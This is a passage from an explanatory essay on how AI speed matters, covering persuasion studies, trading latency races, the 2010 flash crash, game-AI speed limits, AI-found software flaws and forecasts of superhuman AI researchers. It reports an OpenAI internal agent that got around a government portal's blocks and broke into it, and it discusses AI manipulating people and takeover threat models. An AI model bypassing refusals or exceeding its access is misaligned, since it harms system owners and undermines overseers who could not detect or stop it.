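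Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51% gain would turn an 8-point shift into one of about 12 points. Personalising the arguments and using larger models both mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting the model to retrieve and use more information, but they also made it less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims.

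This suggests that speed and density of information explain the effect better than personal data does. But that may not hold for a company with years of records of someone's behaviour, which could reveal more than the personal information used in an experiment. Recommender systems depend on such records. Personal data may therefore be more useful for choosing which subjects reach a person than for improving an argument once the conversation has started.

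*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Earlier systems had been no more persuasive than people on average.

Typed conversation gives a fast writer an advantage, which may account for part of the result. A person typing at the average speed of 52 words a minute can write at most 520 words in ten minutes, while an average reader can read about 2,400. An AI can use that difference to include more facts, but if it writes more than about 4.6 times as fast as the typist, the reader can't keep up. The gap would be much smaller in speech, because people talk about three times as fast as they type.

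The experiments tested AI that was trying to persuade people, which most chatbots aren't supposed to do unless asked. But people discuss politics with ordinary chatbots too, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Even a small average shift could matter in a close election if one side held many more of these conversations.

### What longer experiments could settle

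There are good reasons to doubt that recommender systems reshape people on a large scale. The biggest election experiments found no measurable change in attitudes. People also choose much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite research that found YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations.

Platforms also have commercial reasons to avoid annoying their users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. This protects them from content they recognise as unwelcome, but it does little about a gradual change in taste, because someone who has come to enjoy gossip won't mark it as unwanted.

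Short experiments can't show how such effects build up. The 2-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues measured couldn't repeat every week for a year, because the total would exceed the 100-degree scale. If the shift faded as soon as people returned to their usual feeds, a year of exposure might leave them no more hostile than a week did. Measuring the same people regularly for a year or more would show whether the effect mostly accumulates or mostly fades.

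The 2020 experiments were limited by their design as well as their duration. Each participant's feed changed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same, so their friends still saw the usual posts, and politicians and publishers still wrote for the usual algorithm. If engagement ranking makes public debate angrier because angry posts reach more people, both groups were exposed to that anger, and comparing them would miss the effect. Platforms could test for this by changing the ranking for whole regions or networks of friends, then comparing what people there post as well as what they think. Outside researchers can't do this with a browser extension, so they would need the platform's co-operation.

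A long study could also test whether a platform changes people's tastes or only serves them. The platform could randomly assign some users to an engagement-ranked feed and others to a simpler one for a year, then show both groups the same random selection of posts for a few weeks. If the two groups chose different posts, the ranking would have changed what people wanted. If they chose similar posts, the extra time people spent with the engagement-ranked feed would mostly reflect tastes they already had.

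## Where reaction speed has already decided outcomes

Being faster can change who wins, but sometimes it only saves time. On a stock exchange, a delay of much less than a second can decide who gets the money. A video app that took an extra second to choose each clip would irritate its users but would probably affect their tastes in much the same way.

In *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders name four possible advantages of AI over people: speed, scale (doing a job in millions of places at once), scope (doing more kinds of work than any one person could) and sophistication (weighing more factors). An AI that is fast and good enough doesn't have to be more accurate than a person. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking which of the four limits a task. Suggested replies to text messages, for example, save so little time that they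 mostly annoy people. An earlier Schneier on Security post (2024) contrasts trading programs, which are faster than people but not better, with chess and Go programs, which win through more sophisticated strategies.

Their question identifies tasks where speed is useful, but not those where it decides the winner. One way to find those is to imagine everyone working at half speed. An agent that files an expense claim in minutes instead of hours would take longer, but the employee would still get the money. In a contest for the last seat on a train, the same person would win, and nobody would lose much from the delay. Only the order of arrival matters there, so people may spend a lot to gain a tiny lead.

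### A race that lasts 46 millionths of a second

Suppose a trading firm is offering shares at £10.00 on the London Stock Exchange when news raises their value to £10.01. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone can buy at the old price and make a penny a share. Several firms notice at once and send orders to buy, while the seller may send a cancellation. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, so the first to arrive succeeds and the rest fail. Economists call this a latency race. Everyone is reacting to the same public news, so nobody needs secret information or a clever forecast.

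Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so researchers couldn't see who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) used the exchange's full record of about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. Shares in each of Britain's hundred largest listed companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79.

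A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, more than 5,000 times the median margin in these races, so people can't compete in them. Margins between machines are so small that chance sometimes decides the winner. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because the exchange's own computers happened to pass on a later one sooner.

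The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in the hundred largest companies. Six firms won 82% of the races. The cost falls on firms that leave offers in the market for others to accept. They expect to lose some races, so they charge everyone slightly more.

Aquilina and colleagues put this charge at 0.53 basis points of the trading that happens outside races. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so someone trading £10,000 of shares would pay about 53p. The average gap between the price a trader paid and the middle of the market was 3.17 basis points, which gives

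0.53 / 3.17 ≈ 17%.

Trading would be cheaper if traders stopped racing to react first. A household would hardly notice the saving, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. They extrapolated the global figure from a few weeks of data from one country, and the data are now more than a decade old.

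These races support Schneier and Sanders's point about trading, that greater speed can turn an activity into a different one. The rule of serving whoever comes first dates from when people traded with each other, and it settled the occasional tie. Now that computers do the trading, the same rule has led firms to race each other using microwave links and specialised hardware.

Most systems that compete at this speed follow fixed rules, such as buying one asset when a related one rises by a certain amount. They show what happens when machines react faster than people, but not what learning adds. A slower system that learned to predict the news could buy before faster systems reacted to it, but its advantage would come from sophistication rather than speed.

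### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Fixed rules can also do damage when they interact quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staff of two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length and adds an analysis of trading records.

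At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out, the company could have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale.

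During the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, at first bought some of the E-Mini contracts being sold, then began trading them with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

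This was a problem because the program based its selling on trading volume. That burst of trading alone would have required it to sell 2,430 contracts, 9% of the 27,000 traded and about 12 times as many as the fast traders had just absorbed. By that measure, the market was busiest when there were hardly any buyers left. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

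At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The selling program wasn't the only cause. Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the market and made buyers scarce, according to *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) statement as a member of the futures regulator. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their usual pattern as prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They could trade quickly, but they weren't willing to hold enough to stop the fall. How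 the program sold is also disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, while another study found that half of its orders accepted whatever price was available.

Speed is only part of the explanation. The program ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for someone to switch it off, and a rule that ignored price would have been risky at any speed. But the steepest part of the fall lasted well under a minute, and by then a person could do little, which is close to what Wiener had warned about in 1960.

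### Slowing a market down

One way exchanges and regulators can reduce the value of speed is with a speed bump, which delays incoming messages by a fixed amount. Delaying every message equally doesn't change which one arrives first, so a speed bump helps only if it treats some messages differently. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but can update the prices of certain waiting orders in the meantime, so a fast trader's order arrives too late to trade at the old price.

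In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at one price. If shares worth £10.01 are on offer at £10.00, the fast traders have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.01. The seller also has until the end of the interval to cancel.

Being faster still helps if news arrives just before the interval closes, when the fast trader can react in time and the slow one can't. If the lead is *d* and the interval lasts *T*, the chance of this is about *d*/*T*. With a lead of 46 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, that is about 1 in 2,200. In today's usual system, the same lead helps in every race. Aquilina and colleagues' figure of 17% is an estimate of what investors would save under a design like this. The firms that win most of the races would lose income, so they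 have a reason to oppose the design.

Trading halts address crashes rather than races. They give people time to check whether a price makes sense and to place new orders. During the five-second pause in the E-mini market in 2010, traders could enter and cancel orders but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, so the pause worked much like a batch auction. In June 2010, American regulators began a pilot scheme that stopped trading in individual shares for five minutes after a sudden large price move. However, nobody can sell during a halt, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts.

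All these remedies require someone who controls the environment. An exchange can change its rules for every participant overnight, but nobody can do that for the whole web.

### Speed limits for game-playing systems

In the late 2010s, AI researchers limited the speed of their game-playing systems. They wanted to know whether the systems could plan and co-operate, and inhuman reflexes would have spoiled the test. The best-known cases are OpenAI Five, which played the five-against-five battle game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the war game StarCraft II. Unlike the trading programs, both combined machine speed with strategies learned from experience.

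Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. It could therefore take up to 450 actions a minute, but averaged 150 to 170. In 2018 OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to a person's. OpenAI said the change made no visible difference to how the system played, and that its strength came more from teamwork than reflexes.

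Players had reasons to doubt that their contest with OpenAI Five was fair. A person may react in 200 milliseconds when waiting for one expected signal, but takes longer to notice an unexpected attack, decide what it means and aim a response. OpenAI Five could keep up the same pace all game without misclicking. It also received the state of the game as a list of numbers, so it could track everything its team could see, while a person has to look around the map.

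OpenAI Five's results in the video game Dota 2 suggest that fast reactions weren't enough to win. It lost both of its matches against professional teams in August 2018, after OpenAI had slowed its reactions. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 with roughly the same reaction time, after OpenAI had trained it with about eight times as much computation. It might have lost in 2019 with slower reactions, so the results don't show how much its speed contributed. The matches also used only a small selection of the game's characters.

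The dispute over AlphaStar was sharper. In matches DeepMind published in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5–0 each. On average, it took fewer actions per minute than either of them, about 280, and responded more slowly, in about 350 milliseconds.

Critics replied that averages hide short bursts of faster play. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. The cap allowed it to take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 a minute, and then none for the next four. In some battles it controlled groups of soldiers on several sides of an enemy with a speed and precision that no person could match. Human averages also include many repeated clicks that have no effect, so a limit based on them was lenient for a system whose clicks all counted.

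This version of AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map without moving the camera. In a live game that January, one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to move the camera, though DeepMind had trained that version for less time.

DeepMind then tightened the rules in consultation with the other professional, Dario Wünsch. The new AlphaStar had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements. One of these actions could combine choosing a unit, an order and a target, so the game might count it as three. Later in 2019, AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. This ranking is better evidence of skill than the original ten wins because AlphaStar beat nearly everyone without bursts of 50 actions a second. It doesn't show that AlphaStar would have won those ten games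 under the new rules.

No single limit could make the contest completely fair, because people and programs differ in precision, attention and fatigue as well as speed. Researchers can learn more by testing a system at several speeds. If its results barely change as its reactions slow down, it is winning because of something other than speed. The same test would work for trading programs or office agents, but companies have little reason to slow down a product that makes money.

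### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

In software security, speed matters for both attackers and defenders. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to get into a program or make it misbehave. When someone finds one, the program's maintainers have to write a fix, and its users then have to install it. The danger lasts from when attackers can use the flaw until users install the fix.

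AI has made the first step much faster. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by 18 November, compared with 48,244 in all of 2025 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

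Attackers have used few of these flaws so far. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had fallen to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (July 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the share at about the same level in November. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that researchers had found with AI. They had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

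Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, the number they exploit can rise as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would exploit 675 of 48,244 flaws, but 1,400 of 100,000. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Estimates of the actual growth in exploitation differ widely. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year show 10% more exploited flaws and 45% more recorded ones. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The two companies may be counting different events or periods. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

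Attackers may also be getting quicker. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that drop could come from the boom in new flaws, because when the catalogue holds more of them, more of the flaws attackers use will be new. Even an instant response to the announcement would have come too late for about 23% of the exploited flaws, which attackers were using on or before the day of publication. That share was 29% in 2025.

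Help Net Security reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 among customers of Synack, a company that sells security testing. Speed decides the outcome only when the repair time and the time attackers need to exploit the flaw are close enough for one side to overtake the other. A company that takes 38 days to repair a flaw is safe by 42 days if attackers need 80. If attackers need only 10, the company is exposed for 28 days, and halving its repair time to 19 days would still leave it exposed for nine.

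The two sides are rarely evenly matched, because fixing a flaw usually takes longer than finding one. In November VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, or about 22 waiting for each one fixed. By Amdahl's law, faster discovery can't speed up the whole process much while people still have to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking anything and persuade users to update.

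Defenders seem to have gained more from AI than attackers so far, according to Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis. Many of the fixes in Google's Chrome browser came from the company's own checks, and attackers get no chance to use a flaw that the company finds and fixes first. This advantage could shrink if the backlog keeps growing, because an attacker with similar tools may find a flaw still waiting for a fix.

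### Months of preparation for four hours of theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft in history was fast only at the end. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the operation to June, when an employee downloaded a program the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the employee's computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' coins.

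In September someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance engineer through a job-hunting site. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, the engineer had two rounds of interviews, one of them on live video, and then downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two colleagues on the wallet team. They waited another nine days before taking any money.

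The hackers' first withdrawals removed 233 million coins of one currency in four minutes, or about $26 million a minute. They were still draining wallets nearly four hours later, while Binance was trying to shut its systems down. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Speed mattered during those four hours, since a faster shutdown would have saved a lot of money. But the hackers got that far through patience and deception, and a faster computer wouldn't have helped them gain an engineer's trust sooner. Binance also had more than four months to discover them. A delay on large withdrawals could have served the same purpose as a trading halt, though it would also have made customers wait for their own money.

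### A response measured in months

Another breach in 2026 began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research Australian spending on medicine. Nobody was trying to steal anything, but the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it tried one government website without success, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

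| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
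| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The portal had refused some of the agent's requests. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around those blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". Government systems never detected the break-in. The portal held statistics rather than individual medical records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's data, but the agent did view some figures and file names that weren't public.

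OpenAI discovered the breach only when it went back through billions of records of agents at work. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's email went to a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody read it for a day and a half.

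The agent would have finished before anyone could respond even if the whole process had been ten times as fast. But the flaw was still there when staff checked it on 15 September, so anyone else who found it could have used it during those 88 days. A faster government response could have cut at most five days, because 83 had passed before OpenAI sent its email. Most of the delay would have been avoided if the portal had raised an alarm when the agent broke in, or if OpenAI had checked the agent's actions while it worked.

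## How near-term the concern is

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an existing system, and it attacked an ordinary government website. Other versions of the concern depend on systems that nobody has built. The table lists one concrete claim about the present, one from forecasts for the next few years and one from speculation.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
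|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent can break into a computer system before anyone responds | Only agents that already exist | More breaches that come to light late | Records showing that monitors usually stop agents in time |
| AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 | Recent progress continues or speeds up, and nobody deliberately slows it | Agents whose open-ended research satisfies experts | Agents that keep failing at long, messy research tasks |
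| A digital mind will think a million times as fast as a person | Human-level ability in every area, at enormous serial speed | A broadly able system that gets much faster without getting worse | Speed gains that level off or cost too much ability |

One case shows that what the first claim describes can happen, but not how often. OpenAI found the breach among billions of records of agents at work, so such events could be rare for any one agent and still happen many times in total. A published count of the harmful actions agents attempted, and of how many a monitor stopped in time, would be more informative than another anecdote.

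Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Someone who thinks the third is fantasy still has reason to want an alarm on the portal, and the breach is not evidence that a mind could run a million times faster than ours.

### Why no robots are needed

Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote his FAQ in 2023, when chatbots could do far less. Like Hinton, he counted pooled learning among the advantages of digital machines. He also argued that a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. One that was good at language but bad at robotics could still form an emotional bond with someone, then manipulate or pay that person to act for it. Organised criminals might carry out a well-paid job without knowing that an AI was paying them.

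He doubts that air gapping a system (cutting it off from the internet) would solve the problem, because its operators still have to talk to it and can be influenced. Companies also make money by connecting their systems to as many people as possible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related argument that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

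The hackers behind the Binance theft worked only through computers. They persuaded an engineer to install their code and took $6.3 billion. But they were people using one hijacked AI tool, so the theft doesn't show that an AI could have planned and carried out the whole operation.

The usual reply is that power over the physical world still depends on people, law and infrastructure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. The shopping agents in Dentsu's test were capable of buying things, but retailers blocked them and a bank delayed some of their payments. Kawale's booking agent couldn't pay for a ticket until he entered his PIN.

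An AI agent that works through people also has to work at their pace. If 90 hours of a 100-hour plan are spent waiting for workers, deliveries and signatures, an agent that does everything else instantly will finish only about 1.1 times as fast as a person, by Amdahl's law. It could get more done by hiring a hundred people at once, but each of them might refuse, do the job badly or report the agent to the police.

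The argument that AI systems could cause harm without robots is strongest when the harm is itself digital. Stealing cryptocurrency or files requires no physical help. The argument is weaker for harms that require a factory or a laboratory, because other people would have to co-operate for weeks or months. Power grids and hospitals fall in between, since software controls some of their equipment. How exposed they are depends largely on what their operators have connected to a network, and people can still change that.

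Bengio's FAQ includes a poll that helps to locate the disagreement. It asks for four probabilities, all assuming that regulation doesn't change much:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend.
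- *D*: even so, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

The middle part is the chance that *B* or *C* happens, or both, if neither makes the other more likely. Someone who puts *A*, *B* and *C* at 50% each and *D* at 80% gets a risk of 7.5%. Lowering *D* to 50% raises the risk to almost 19%. The formula doesn't include robots. Speed raises the risk mainly by lowering *D*, because defences that depend on a person noticing in time work less well against a fast system. Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about the danger if one trusts banks, courts and network engineers more than the other does.

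### Adoption at human speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that buys it has to change how its staff work, which takes much longer.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also required new training and hiring.

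Development is also slower in the real world because mistakes there can do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let an unready car learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines beat people at chess partly because people are slow. But they argue that most work doesn't need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

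The flash crash of 2010 complicates this view. The selling program was a narrow tool and did what its users had told it to do, yet the market as a whole got out of control. An automatic trading halt stopped the fall, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards of that kind. They also favour monitoring, audits and giving each system access only to what its job requires.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that the same will hold for persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since proved more persuasive than elite debaters in typed conversation. That result weakens the general idea behind the second prediction but doesn't refute the prediction itself, because participants lose very little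 by changing an opinion in an experiment.

Estimates of how fast people are adopting AI depend on whether researchers count users or hours. Narayanan says in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption happens at human speed, and he estimates that people use generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate predates the current agents. Kemp's figure of 3.24 billion users is compatible with such a low share because it doesn't measure how much time people spend using AI.

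The argument about adoption fits hospitals better than AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the pace of research doesn't directly matter. The Medicare breach is hard to reconcile with this, because Australia hadn't adopted OpenAI's internal agent and the agent still got into its website. An institution that adopts AI slowly avoids some mistakes of its own but is still exposed to agents that other people run.

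In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They haven't changed their minds since. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

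### Ten times the effective compute each year

Genewein and colleagues base their projection on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power available with how well software uses it. If a new algorithm needs a third as much computation to reach the same result, effective compute triples without any new chips. They multiply three yearly growth rates from roughly the past decade:

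1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25.

Rounded down, the estimated growth in effective compute is tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade and ten billionfold in ten years.

A small change in any factor makes a large difference after a few years. If spending stopped growing, the yearly growth rate would be 4.5, which gives about 90-fold growth after three years. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the rate to 22.5 and the three-year growth to about 11,000-fold. They stress this uncertainty. They consider a rate of 10 conservative, but allow that today's methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

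Their most cautious scenario assumes no new breakthroughs in what AI can do. If the cost of running a given AI job keeps falling by three-quarters each year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The MirrorCode run that cost $2,600 would cost about $41 in three years. Many more people could then afford work that only a few companies can buy now, including attacks on computer systems and defences against them. This scenario needs only part of the recent trend to continue, so it is easier to believe than forecasts of much more capable AI.

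The projection is mostly about throughput and ability, because more effective compute doesn't make each system faster by the same amount. An operator could use a thousandfold increase to run more copies, train larger models or let them reason for longer. A single answer might still take as long as it does now, or longer if the model reasons for longer.

Genewein and colleagues also exclude robotics, other interfaces to the physical world, and legal limits from their study. Their figures so can't settle the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, which is largely about those limits. They don't rule out the possibility that AI will turn out to be a "normal technology".

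### Superhuman AI researchers in 2027

AI that improves AI could accelerate progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now expects this soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

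AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* includes speed in its definition of a superhuman researcher. The system has to do the job of the best human researcher, do it faster, and be cheap enough to run in many copies.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the exponent, the speedup due to AI is

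2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes about seven months. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. But METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and the same calculation turns that into anything from 1.2 to 2.4.

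A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires a larger speedup in people's own work, by Amdahl's law, because progress also depends on chips and experiments.

The forecasters extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive.

| What they extended | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match a speedup of 1.7 today | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
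| The speedup in software research for each point gained on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much more they get done with AI | Mid-2028 |

The estimates are close together, but they aren't independent. Several of them draw on Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, so a mistake there would shift more than one date. METR's programming trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust the last row.

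The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In April 2025, *Introducing AI 2027* described the group's scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, so the team expected events to move more slowly. One year later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. They also admitted that nobody knew how long a coding task an AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, although their earlier method was based on that threshold.

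Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Lifland's median date for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast in response to new evidence, but a date that moved three years because of one report could move back because of another.

### Replies to the 2027 forecast

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

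Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the forecasts overstate what AI can do outside benchmarks. He uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI on tasks that staff gave to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

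A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, AI would reach the benchmark estimate on real work in 20 months, so the gap alone would delay the forecast outcome without refuting the forecast. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is stronger evidence against them. But staff may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the models, and that would hide some of the improvement. Agents that fail often can also speed up research if people can spot the failures quickly.

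Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, progress should stay fast for a given amount of chips and staff. Comparing companies with different budgets would help separate the two explanations.

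*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, tested research judgement more directly. The team gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model use.

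Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Better models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence about 2027, but the method is well suited to testing the forecast. The forecast will become much more credible if agents start to pass such reviews regularly, and it will be wrong if they keep failing through 2027.

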